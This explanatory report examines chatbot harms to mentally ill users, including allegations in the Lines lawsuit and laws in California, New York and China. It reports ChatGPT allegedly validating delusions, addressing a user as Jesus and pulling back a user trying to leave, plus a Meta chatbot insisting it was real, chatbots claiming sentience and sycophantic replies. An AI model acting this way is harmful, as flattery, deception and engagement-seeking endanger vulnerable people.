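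In February 2025 he had a manic episode on a flight, and the crew diverted the plane. On 1 March he told ChatGPT that he believed he was "the son of man", and later that he was worried about being "in a crazy delusion". His lawyers allege that ChatGPT described his experience as possibly a divine calling and later spoke to him as Jesus. He attempted suicide at the end of March and survived.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI responded that its models encourage people who express thoughts of self-harm to seek immediate help, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026).

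A ban on people with bipolar disorder would have removed Lines from ChatGPT before the episode began. But he had used it for well over a year with no reported trouble, and the dangerous period before his suicide attempt lasted about seven weeks. A limit that took effect when he said he might be deluded would have covered the last four of those weeks and let him keep using it for meal plans the rest of the time.

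His lawyers want OpenAI to end conversations about self-harm automatically, refuse questions about suicide methods, warn users about dependency and submit to independent audits. They do not ask the company to bar people with his diagnosis. In Tech Justice Law's *OpenAI Ignored Internal Research*, they argue that basic protections for everyone would also have protected disabled users.

*OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) reports that the organisations behind the suit call it the first to focus on OpenAI's effect on disabled people. Its seven claims cover defective design, missing warnings, other negligence, unlicensed medical advice and unfair business practices, but not disability discrimination. The lawyers treat the user's disability as a reason OpenAI should have foreseen the harm.

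### Discrimination, stigma and concealment

An operator that excluded people like Lines could violate disability law. The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits businesses open to the public from using eligibility rules that screen out disabled people, unless the rules are necessary for providing the service. A business may turn away someone who poses a "direct threat", but the threat must be to other people. Safety rules must be based on actual risks, not stereotypes. American courts disagree about whether the Act covers businesses that exist only online, so it might not apply to a chatbot company. Britain's Equality Act more clearly covers online services.

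A crisis limit is easier to defend because it depends on what a person writes and applies to anyone who writes it. It could still affect disabled people more than others, and an operator might then have to show that the limit was proportionate.

Excluding people by diagnosis would also insult the many who have never had trouble with a chatbot, because it would imply that the company considers them incompetent or dangerous. People with schizophrenia already face this belief when they look for work or housing.

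A practical objection is that people would hide their symptoms. Research on psychotherapy supports this. In *"It Is Never Okay to Talk About Suicide"* (2020), Blanchard and Farber studied 66 clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy per cent said they had feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being sent to hospital against their will. Losing access to a chatbot is much less frightening, but users could easily avoid it by leaving out one sentence about their symptoms.

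Concealment would make screening less accurate. If half the people whom the test would have caught learned to hide the signs, its sensitivity would fall from 90% to 45%. At a risk of 0.15%, it would correctly flag 675 of a million users and still wrongly flag 9,985, so only about 6% of flags would be right. The chatbot would also lose information that could have made its replies safer. Lines told ChatGPT about both his diagnosis and his fear of being deluded, and a better-designed product could have responded well to either.

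### What a restricted user would lose

Many of the people these rules would affect already use general chatbots for support. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) surveyed 812 patients with a diagnosed disorder who were seeking psychotherapy at a German hospital, and found that 30% had used a chatbot for their mental health. According to research cited in *What Users Cannot See* (2026), chatbots are now among the most common mental health resources for American adults with a diagnosis.

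The best-known evidence that a generative chatbot can help comes from a trial of Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built to treat mental illness. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks, with another four weeks of optional use, while the other 104 had no access to it.

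Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder, significantly more than in the control group.

These percentages compare users with their own earlier condition. Some people recover without treatment, so the effect of the chatbot itself is probably smaller than 51%. But the trial is useful for judging a restriction because it compared Therabot users with a control group that had no access to it. Almost three-quarters of the Therabot users were receiving no medication or other therapy, so for many of them the realistic alternative to a chatbot may have been no treatment.

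Other studies suggest more modest benefits. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combines trials of chatbots that teach people to question unhelpful thoughts and change their habits. It measures the effect as *d*, the difference between the average scores of chatbot users and the control group, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). In ten studies with 1,301 participants, *d* for depression was −0.40. If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user ended up less depressed than about 66% of the control group. In eight studies of anxiety, *d* was −0.03, which is practically no effect. The results for depression varied a lot from study to study, so the average may not describe any particular product well.

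The benefits may not last. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites one review that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months. It cites another that found that only 16% of treatments using language models had been rigorously tested for efficacy.

Newer research has not settled the matter. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, an app for improving wellbeing before people become ill. When asked about using it, 58% of participants spontaneously mentioned better overall wellbeing, but some of the effects may have come from feeling supported or wanting to please the researchers, who could not rule this out. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) follows 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to 12 months. Because it did not assign them at random, it cannot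 separate the chatbot's effect from ordinary recovery.

### From therapy chatbots to ChatGPT

These results apply only partly to general chatbots. Therabot's developers trained it on examples of good therapeutic practice that they had written themselves, and gave it a button for contacting emergency help. Staff checked its conversations and were ready to intervene. ChatGPT has no clinical team supervising each conversation, and training on users' ratings can make a general chatbot sycophantic. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, said no generative chatbot was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

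People also engage far less with self-guided mental health programmes in ordinary life than in trials, according to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026). General chatbots have an advantage here because people open them for other reasons and start talking about their distress without first looking for a mental health app.

The most direct test is to randomly assign people to a therapy chatbot, a general one or neither. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 185 adults. This pilot had about 60 people in each group, too few to detect a modest difference between the two chatbots or a rare harm from either.

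The German patients' answers suggest that general chatbots are least helpful in a crisis. Of the 121 patients who had used one in a personal crisis, 82 found it unhelpful, although patients generally rated their chatbots positively. An unhelpful chatbot is not necessarily harmful, and the survey missed anyone whose chatbot had helped enough that they never went to the clinic. A block would also have stopped the 39 patients who found a chatbot helpful in a crisis from using one.

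The best evidence of benefit concerns people with depression. Therabot's trial did not test it as a treatment for psychosis or mania, the conditions in which it seems most dangerous for a chatbot to agree with the user. A broad ban on chatbot use by people with mental illness would mostly affect those with common conditions such as depression and anxiety, but the case for a ban is strongest for the much smaller number who are acutely psychotic.

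### When illness impairs consent

Restricting people's choices for their own good is called paternalism. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished a hard form, which overrides choices that people make freely and knowingly, from a soft form, which intervenes only when a choice is not really voluntary. John Stuart Mill, who generally opposed paternalism, thought it right to seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man did not want to fall into the river.

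Acute psychosis can make a choice involuntary in a similar way. The British patient in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recalled, "At the time, I believed I was thinking more clearly than ever". He had slept about five hours in six nights, and he refused an antipsychotic partly because of what ChatGPT had told him. His continued use of the chatbot is hard to describe as an informed decision to accept its risks.

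This argument supports a limit only while the person's judgement is impaired. English law presumes that adults can make their own decisions. To show that someone lacks this capacity, an assessor must find that an impairment of the mind stops them from understanding, remembering or weighing the relevant information, or from communicating a choice. Neither a diagnosis nor an unwise decision is enough. Someone with schizophrenia who is well can therefore decide about chatbots as freely as anyone else. Psychiatrists make such assessments routinely, but an operator that sees only text is poorly placed to do so.

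### Plans agreed with a clinician

The British patient's doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act, which allows up to 28 days of compulsory assessment, and wrote "no ChatGPT" into a care plan for his devices. Shah and Morrin acknowledge that the ban interfered with his right to receive information under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They considered it proportionate because he lacked the capacity to decide about chatbot use and the ban was temporary and under continuing review.

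His detention ended after about two weeks, and the limit stayed in place with his consent. During a later voluntary stay at a private hospital, he refused his antipsychotic again. This time his doctors judged that he had the capacity to refuse and stopped prescribing it, although they disagreed with him. He had been unable to make a decision about his treatment only a short time earlier, and a permanent exclusion could not have allowed for that change.

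Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe a gentler plan for the 19-year-old who called his chatbot Noah. He and his clinicians agreed that he would delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use it only for short tasks under supervision. A new conversation could then not build on Noah's earlier replies affirming that all chemicals are poisons. The team concentrated on the danger of skipping medication and did not argue with him about whether Noah was right.

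Neither case can show that the limits worked, because both patients were also receiving other treatment. Such plans also reach only people who are already in care and whose clinicians think to ask about chatbots. But they avoid several objections to exclusion. The person deciding has met the patient and is much less likely than software to restrict someone by mistake, and the limit can end when the patient recovers. Operators could make these plans easier to follow by, for example, letting users lock the memory setting so that only a person they had named could unlock it.

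### Self-exclusion and the experience of gambling

Self-exclusion requires no diagnosis or surveillance, because users choose to block their own access. It has the longest history in gambling. In Great Britain, people can register with a scheme called Gamstop for six months, a year or five years, and every licensed online gambling company must then turn them away. They cannot cancel early, because the scheme is meant to hold them to their decision when the urge to gamble returns.

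Self-exclusion schemes seem to help, though some people gamble despite them. In *One Decade of Self Exclusion* (2010), Nelson and colleagues interviewed 113 people who had banned themselves from Missouri's casinos four to ten years earlier. Most were gambling less and had fewer problems. But half of those who had tried to enter a casino in the state had got in, and signing up seemed to have helped more than enforcement did. People who also had treatment or joined a self-help group did better than the rest. The study had no control group, and people tend to sign up when their gambling is at its worst, so some would have improved anyway. In a Swedish survey by Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020), more than a third of online gamblers who had excluded themselves nationally had still gambled while excluded.

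Enforcement would be harder for chatbots than for gambling. A gambling company takes payments and has to know who its customers are, while many chatbots are free and some work without an account. A shared register would make it harder to switch to another chatbot, but it would also list people who had reason to fear for their mental health, and a leak could be very damaging. Separate schemes run by each operator would be less effective but much safer. If signing up does more good than enforcement, as in Missouri, even a scheme with many gaps might be worthwhile.

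Users also have to recognise that they need it. Someone with an emotional dependence may know this, as many gamblers do, but someone who is becoming manic often feels better than ever and sees no reason to stop. That person would have to decide in advance. Some psychiatric patients already write instructions while they are well for their care when they are ill. A user with bipolar disorder could likewise arrange for a lock that starts after three nights of constant messaging, and choose a relative who must agree before it is removed.

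A simple lock might also help someone who wants to stop but finds it hard to leave the conversation. Lines's lawyers allege that he tried to end contact with ChatGPT on 5 April 2025, about a week after his suicide attempt, and that it answered with long messages designed to draw him back. A lock could have let him leave without arguing with the chatbot.

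## Warnings, disclosures and break reminders

A lock keeps working after the user has changed their mind, but a warning depends on the user taking notice when it appears. Lawmakers like warnings anyway, because they exclude nobody and ask little of the company. Chatbot laws use four kinds, and each needs something different from the user:

| Message | What has to happen for it to prevent harm |
|---|---|
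| "This is not a human" | The user believed that a person was replying, and becomes less trusting or less attached on learning otherwise |
| "This may be unsuitable for you" | The user, or a parent, recognises that the description fits and stays away or takes more care |
| "Take a break" | The user stops for long enough to sleep or talk to someone else |
| Referral to a crisis line | The user contacts the line and gets help, and the chatbot's later replies do not undo it |

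A notice that the chatbot is not human could work just by correcting a user's mistaken belief. The other messages can work only if users act on them, and those users are often exhausted, attached to the chatbot or in despair.

### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the companion chatbot law that took effect on 1 January 2026, uses all four messages. Operators must state that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. Operators also may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The protocol requirement goes beyond a warning because it also covers what the chatbot produces.

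California's law requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the statute does not explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies give the notice even if they expect many users to realise that the chatbot is not human.

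When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the minor is talking to AI. At least every three hours during a continuing interaction, they must remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. They must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and to stop the chatbot from telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

Three hours is a long interval between reminders. Adam Raine allegedly used ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day. If the law had applied to him and OpenAI had known his age, he would have seen one reminder with 3.7 hours of use in a single sitting, and none with the time split equally between two.

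From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. They do not have to report how many users then contacted a crisis line, so the reports may not show whether the referrals helped. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

An earlier draft would have required reminders for all users at the start of each interaction and every three hours after that, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It would also have made operators take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The final law dropped that design rule and kept the regular reminders only for users known to be minors.

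*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a second California statute, signed in September 2026, repeals all three duties towards known minors and replaces them with more detailed rules for operators that admit children. The repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start on 1 July, so the three-hour reminder seems to lapse for six months. The general notice that the chatbot is not human, the suitability statement and the crisis protocol remain.

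### Does it help to know that a chatbot is not human?

Most users already know when they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot meant to change their minds about a policy. At least 98% of those who saw no label still recognised it as AI, and 29.5% of them falsely remembered seeing a label. A prominent label made practically no difference to how far the chatbot moved opinions, which was 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and 13.1 points with one.

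A label could still weaken attachment, even if it does not change opinions. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which students in Germany spent 15 minutes exchanging answers to personal questions with an unseen partner. The answers came from either a person or a language model, and the researchers varied what they told participants about the source. Among 334 participants, average closeness afterwards was 3.72 for those who thought their partner was an AI and 4.17 for those who thought it was human, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. But closeness still grew by about a point during the conversation among those who thought their partner was an AI.

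This probably overstates what a notice would do for companion users, because the experiment compared people who knew the truth with people the researchers had deceived. Someone who deliberately downloaded an AI companion has not been deceived. The study also excluded people with mental health problems, so it cannot show how the users of most concern would react.

A few users mistake a chatbot for a person. Reuters reported in August 2025 on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old stroke survivor in New Jersey who set out to meet a flirtatious Meta chatbot, fell on the way and later died. The chat included the kind of notice he needed, saying that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot repeatedly told him that it was real.

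Such contradictions are easy to produce. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that models playing a role were less likely to disclose that they were AI when their persona description was longer. The chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs also often claimed to be sentient, so users shown one notice every three hours would see many statements to the contrary in between.

A chatbot could instead disclose its nature in its own replies. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that people who rated conversations liked chatbots less, and had less confidence in their reliability, when the chatbots did this. It does not report a similar drop in emotional trust, which is probably closer to what keeps an attached user coming back.

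### Warnings about flattery and persuasion

A more specific warning gives users information they may lack. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings with 2,610 people, who each used a chatbot to discuss a real quarrel. The chatbot was instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. One group saw no banner, a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", and a third saw "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw the same warning as the third, with an added sentence about harm to relationships and wellbeing.

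The not-human banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The results for the two stronger warnings, as fractions of a standard deviation (*d*) compared with no banner, were:

| Outcome | Warning about sycophancy | The same warning plus its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's moral qualities | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| User's belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
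| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

People therefore thought slightly less of the chatbot, but they felt just as understood and cared for, and its flattery influenced them about as much as before. The data are still compatible with a reduction of up to 0.2 in how right users felt, but that would be a modest benefit for a banner that stayed on screen throughout a short conversation. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, even a perfect reasoner who knew about the sycophancy was sometimes misled, and real people seem to make less use of such knowledge.

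Disclosing the chatbot's actual instructions worked better. Some of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants read these instructions, which included the position the chatbot would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. Their opinions changed by an average of 6.3 points, about half the usual effect, and they argued back more in their own minds.

The difference may be that these participants knew which claims to resist. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with whatever the user already thinks, so the user has no opposing claim to resist. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to the disclosure, and someone using a companion chatbot might see it hundreds of times.

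People also struggle to apply a general warning to a particular reply. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes shoppers who read a warning that a chatbot would promote some products and saw "Sponsored" labels beside those products. Only 35.1% could identify which ones the chatbot had promoted.

### Break reminders and crisis referrals

In August 2025, OpenAI added a break reminder to ChatGPT. According to Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?*, a pop-up appears during long sessions with the question "is this a good time for a break?" The user has to select "Keep chatting" to continue, which takes only a moment. A person who badly wants to continue will do it without thinking.

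The closest evidence comes from other media. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) reviews studies in which reminders, time limits and lockouts reduced mindless scrolling but also annoyed people. Its own experiment slowed down a chatbot during short writing tasks and did not test whether anyone stopped using it. It is uncertain how far the scrolling findings apply to companion chatbots, because a chatbot that seems to need the user is harder to leave than a feed of strangers' videos.

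*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings inside ordinary chatbot conversations. All participants first used their chatbots without visible warnings and then with them, so other changes between the two periods could explain any difference in behaviour. *Safety Nudges* recommends avoiding redundant warnings and letting users control how often warnings appear. That would suit most people, but a dependent user could make the warnings less frequent.

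Crisis referrals can plausibly do more than the other messages, because they lead to a person who can help. For a 2007 study, Gould and colleagues interviewed 1,085 suicidal callers to American crisis lines and found they were less suicidal by the end of the call. The study had no comparison group and covered only people who had already decided to call. For chatbots, much depends on whether the referral gets the user to call. The chatbot should also change its own replies when it makes a referral, which Adam Raine's father says did not happen in his son's case.

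### When a reminder may hurt

Reminders could also do harm. In a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that an isolated person may feel even lonelier when told that their only source of support is not human. They also suggest that some people confide in chatbots because software will not judge them, and that confiding makes people feel closer to the chatbot, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken.

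Some evidence suggests that knowing one is talking to an AI can itself hurt. A companion chatbot user quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) wrote, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", and added that it felt as if there was no one else. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes earlier research in which people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. But the chatbot user was sad without any reminder, and neither source shows that a notice makes people worse off over time.

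The claim about confiding has weaker support. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, participants who believed their partner was an AI revealed no more about themselves than the others and wrote shorter answers. The participants were students answering set questions and may have had little to hide, so the experiment does not show whether a lonely person at home would confide more in an AI.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's most serious concern is that a reminder could encourage a suicidal user to try to join the chatbot in its own reality. They cite a young person whose final message expressed such a wish. The message shows that the wish can occur, but not that a reminder would cause it. They don't call for abandoning reminders, but want studies of when to send them and when to hold them back. SB 243 instead requires reminders at fixed intervals, so one could appear in the middle of a conversation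 about suicide.

### Design first, then guards, then warnings

Safety engineers usually remove a hazard through design if they can, put a guard between it and the user if they cannot, and warn about any danger that remains. ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety, follows this order. Warnings come last because they leave the hazard in place and rely on every user to read, understand and act on them each time.

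For chatbots, removing the hazard could mean training a model not to endorse delusions. A guard could be software that stops a roleplay when the user mentions suicide, or a time limit that the user cannot dismiss. A banner is a warning, and a pop-up with a "Keep chatting" button is in practice a warning too, because the user can dismiss it.

American product law has a similar rule, set out in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. Under the official commentary, a manufacturer who can reasonably design out a risk should generally do so rather than rely on a warning that would leave a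 significant part of the risk in place.

The commentary gives the example of a worker who loses his balance on a moving garbage truck and catches his foot in the compactor. Although the truck had a large warning to keep hands and feet away, he can still argue that it needed a guard, because no warning can stop a person from slipping. The previous Restatement, from 1965, had let sellers assume that people would read and obey a warning.

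The Restatement does not bind courts, and state law varies. A plaintiff who challenges a product's design, rather than its warnings, must also show that a reasonable alternative design existed. If none existed, an adequate warning is normally enough.

A company could object that a chatbot's agreeableness, unlike a compactor's moving parts, is part of what people want, and that adults should be free to choose a flattering companion after reading a warning. This objection is fair for people who can weigh the warning, but much weaker for someone whose judgement the conversation has already begun to affect.

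### A user who knows it is software

Pierre and colleagues describe a patient, a medical professional, who tried to reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. She believed that he had left something of himself in the software, but she did not think the chatbot was a person. A notice that it was not human would have given her no new information and would not have contradicted her belief about her brother.

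Such notices may also address the wrong belief. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) cites a study in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent was a better predictor of changing one's mind on general knowledge questions than seeing it as conscious. A user can accept that a chatbot has no feelings and still treat it as an authority or as a channel for messages from somewhere else.

The other messages would have been little better. She had never been psychotic, so she had no obvious reason to think a suitability warning applied to her. A crisis referral triggered by talk of suicide might never have appeared, because her questions were about her brother. A break might have helped, since she had hardly slept, but she would have had to take it while eager for an answer. A chatbot that kept to its first answer, that it could never replace her brother, would have protected her better than a banner above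 the conversation.

### When a warning is enough

A warning is enough when the danger comes mainly from a fact that the user does not know but could act on. An adult choosing a companion chatbot may not realise that the company stores intimate conversations, or that it could change the character's personality or close the service. Telling people this before they become attached lets them decide how much to confide. A notice that the chatbot is not human can also protect someone who would otherwise be fooled, as long as the chatbot does not contradict it.

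A warning is not enough to address flattery, delusions or dependence where a company could reasonably change the chatbot's behaviour. Most affected users already know what the warning would tell them, and those in most danger are often the least able to act on it. Ibrahim and colleagues fear that warnings may give a false sense of protection. Warnings are still cheap enough to require alongside safer design, as long as a company cannot use them to excuse leaving a dangerous design unchanged.

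## Required changes to chatbot design

A law that requires safer chatbots has to define "safer", and lawmakers can do this in three ways. They can ban or require a specific feature, such as push notifications. They can set a result the product must achieve, such as never encouraging a child to self-harm, and let the operator choose the method. Or they can require a process in which the operator assesses the risks, documents its response and submits to an independent audit.

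Rules about specific features are the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can check whether notifications are off, for example. But an operator can follow them and still sell a dangerous product. Rules that require a result address the harm more directly, but a chatbot's replies vary so much that nobody can prove it will never give a bad one. Rules that require a process can adapt to new models, but they may produce little except paperwork if the law doesn't set a minimum level of safety.

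### How a product standard can become a ban

AB 1064, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025, set a result. A companion chatbot for children had to be "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour:

1. encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
2. offering therapy without professional supervision, or discouraging a child from seeking help
3. encouraging a child to harm others or break the law
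4. sexual interaction
5. excessive sycophancy
6. putting engagement ahead of the other safeguards

Suppose a chatbot encourages disordered eating in one conversation in a million and has three million conversations a day with minors. The operator can foresee about three such failures a day, though not which conversations they will occur in. The chatbot is therefore foreseeably capable of the behaviour, however much the operator has done to prevent it, and the only certain way to comply is to exclude minors.

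In his veto message, which the legislature reprints in *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025), Newsom called the behaviour on the list "abhorrent" and supported the bill's aim. He worried about a ban because "it is imperative that adolescents learn how to safely interact with AI systems". He promised to work on a new bill the following year.

His argument applies to a test of what a chatbot is capable of, but it is much weaker against a rule requiring reasonable precautions, because an operator can comply without being perfect. Newsom signed such a rule in September 2026.

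### What Adam's Law requires

SB 1119, officially named Adam's Law, uses all three kinds of rule. From July 2027, operators that let children use their chatbots must take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 behaviours. Many come from AB 1064, but the list also includes simulating romantic interest, claiming to be sentient, discouraging breaks and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. A court would consider what the operator had done to prevent a bad reply, so one such reply does not automatically break the law.

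The law also sets defaults that only a parent can change. Memory of past conversations and push notifications are off, a session lasts at most an hour, and a child can spend at most two hours a day across all of the operator's companion chatbots.

Companies must assess the risks of any new or substantially modified chatbot before releasing it. An independent auditor must then check compliance by January 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, so many small companion apps may go years without one. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit.

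Early descriptions of the bill can mislead because the legislature weakened it late in the process. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) analyses the version heard in July, which required annual audits and gave researchers access to anonymised audit data. A later draft would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of specified harms to minors, according to the bill digests published by CalMatters. The enacted law has no such general duty. An operator could therefore meet every specific requirement and still offer a chatbot that is dangerous in a way the legislature did not list, although people could still sue under other laws.

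### Check every user's age or protect everyone

An operator covered by Adam's Law must either establish each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Establishing ages also allows it to shut children out, so in practice it has three options:

| Operator's choice | Cost to the operator | What adults get |
|---|---|---|
| Establish ages and admit children | Age checks, a separate children's version, parental controls, risk assessments and audits | The ordinary product, once the operator knows they are adults |
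| Establish ages and exclude children | Age checks and a published description of them, plus the loss of young users | The ordinary product, once the operator knows they are adults |
| Treat everyone as a child | No age checks at first, but every user gets the restricted product | No memory, romance or long sessions by default |

Establishing age may cost little for chatbots used through an app, because the phone's operating system will supply an age range. Checking browser users is more expensive. Eichen and Leong explain that operators will have to follow standards the state's attorney general is writing for social media, and the proposed standards do not accept a user's own statement of age.

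An operator can avoid these checks by treating everyone as a child, but this could drive adults away. An adult who wanted a third hour of conversation would still have to show their age, because the operator may not relax the default settings until it actually knows the user is not a child. It is also unclear whether an operator that never establishes ages must carry out the risk assessments and audits, since the law applies those duties to operators that admit children "once age has been determined".

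Companies that exclude children have the fewest legal duties, so Newsom's worry about a ban still partly applies. A company that earns little from teenagers may decide they are not worth an audit and the risk of a fine. A negligent violation can bring a fine of up to $5,000 per affected child, or $50 million for 10,000 children. A company with many young users has more reason to build a version for them, which AB 1064 might have made legally impossible.

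### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a stricter law in late October 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers almost any generative AI that holds a conversation, except narrow tools such as customer service bots that cannot discuss anything else. The law therefore covers ChatGPT, whether or not a court would call it a companion.

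An operator may provide an unsafe feature only to someone it has determined, by an approved method, to be an adult. Gioino (2026) points out in *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human* that the ban therefore protects users of unconfirmed age as well as known minors. Adults who don't prove their age will get the restricted chatbot.

| | AB 1064 (vetoed) | Adam's Law | New York's law |
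|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Not foreseeably capable of six behaviours | Reasonable measures against 14 behaviours, plus default settings | No listed feature "at any point" in an interaction |
| Flattery | Putting validation ahead of accuracy or the child's safety | Excessive praise or flattery, out of proportion to the context | Any flattery or sycophancy |
| Memory | No separate rule | Off by default, but a parent can turn it on | No use of health or personal details from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago |

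New York's law does not mention reasonable measures. A court might treat one flattering reply as a slip rather than a "design feature", but the law sets no threshold. The law also bans outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, and unsolicited questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that "it's unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which addresses an earlier version of the bill, The Business Council predicts that it would effectively ban minors from using chatbots. Newsom had made the same objection to AB 1064.

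New York's memory rule is so broad that it can work against safety. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die, the law seems to prevent the chatbot from using that information when she asks an ambiguous question on Tuesday. California's definition of memory makes an exception for information needed to keep a child safe. New York's statute has no such exception, though the state's attorney general can write regulations and might be able to add one.

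Only the attorney general can enforce New York's law, and penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. In California, a child who suffers actual harm can also sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

### China's rules for human-like AI

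China also protects adults directly. Its Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services took effect in July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Operators may not design their services to replace human relationships or induce dependence. They must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

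Enforcing a ban on a design goal, unlike a ban on a feature, requires evidence of what the company intended. Chinese regulators can probably demand internal documents more easily than an American court can. But a chatbot can make people dependent even if nobody intended it to. The two-hour reminder has the same weakness as California's three-hour one. The measures also prohibit content that the state considers a threat to national security, so other countries could not adopt them in full without adopting censorship.

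### What each change is meant to prevent

**Reducing sycophancy** is meant to interrupt the feedback loop behind chatbot-linked delusions. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, users were misled less often when fewer replies were sycophantic. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery affected people's judgement within a single conversation. No trial has tested whether a less sycophantic chatbot prevents delusions over several weeks.

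**Turning memory off** is meant to stop a chatbot from building on an old delusion or attachment. The 19-year-old who called his chatbot Noah agreed with his clinicians to do this, but he was also receiving medication, so his recovery is weak evidence that turning memory off helps. The best evidence comes from a test of long conversations, in which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of relevant replies after researchers added 350 earlier messages, up from 30.0% without them.

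*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), the source of that finding, did not test memory that carries over between conversations. In light of the finding, Adam's Law also has a weakness, because it lets 16- and 17-year-olds reopen a stored conversation, which could bring back all the earlier messages at once. The law requires operators to protect this age group from safeguards weakening over time before giving them memory by default, but the rule on stored conversations is separate.

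**A ban on claims of sentience** is aimed at both attachment and the belief that the chatbot is a trapped or divine being. Chatbots made such claims in about a fifth of their messages in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied earlier. Stopping these claims would at least remove false evidence for the belief. It may do little to reduce attachment, because participants in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment grew closer to a partner they knew was an AI.

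**Session limits** are meant to reduce dependence and leave time for sleep. The two-hour limit would have cut Adam Raine's alleged average use of 3.7 hours a day nearly in half if it had applied to him, OpenAI had known his age, and his parents had not lifted it. Heavy use and loneliness are correlated, but neither is known to cause the other. A teenager who reaches the limit on one service can also open another.

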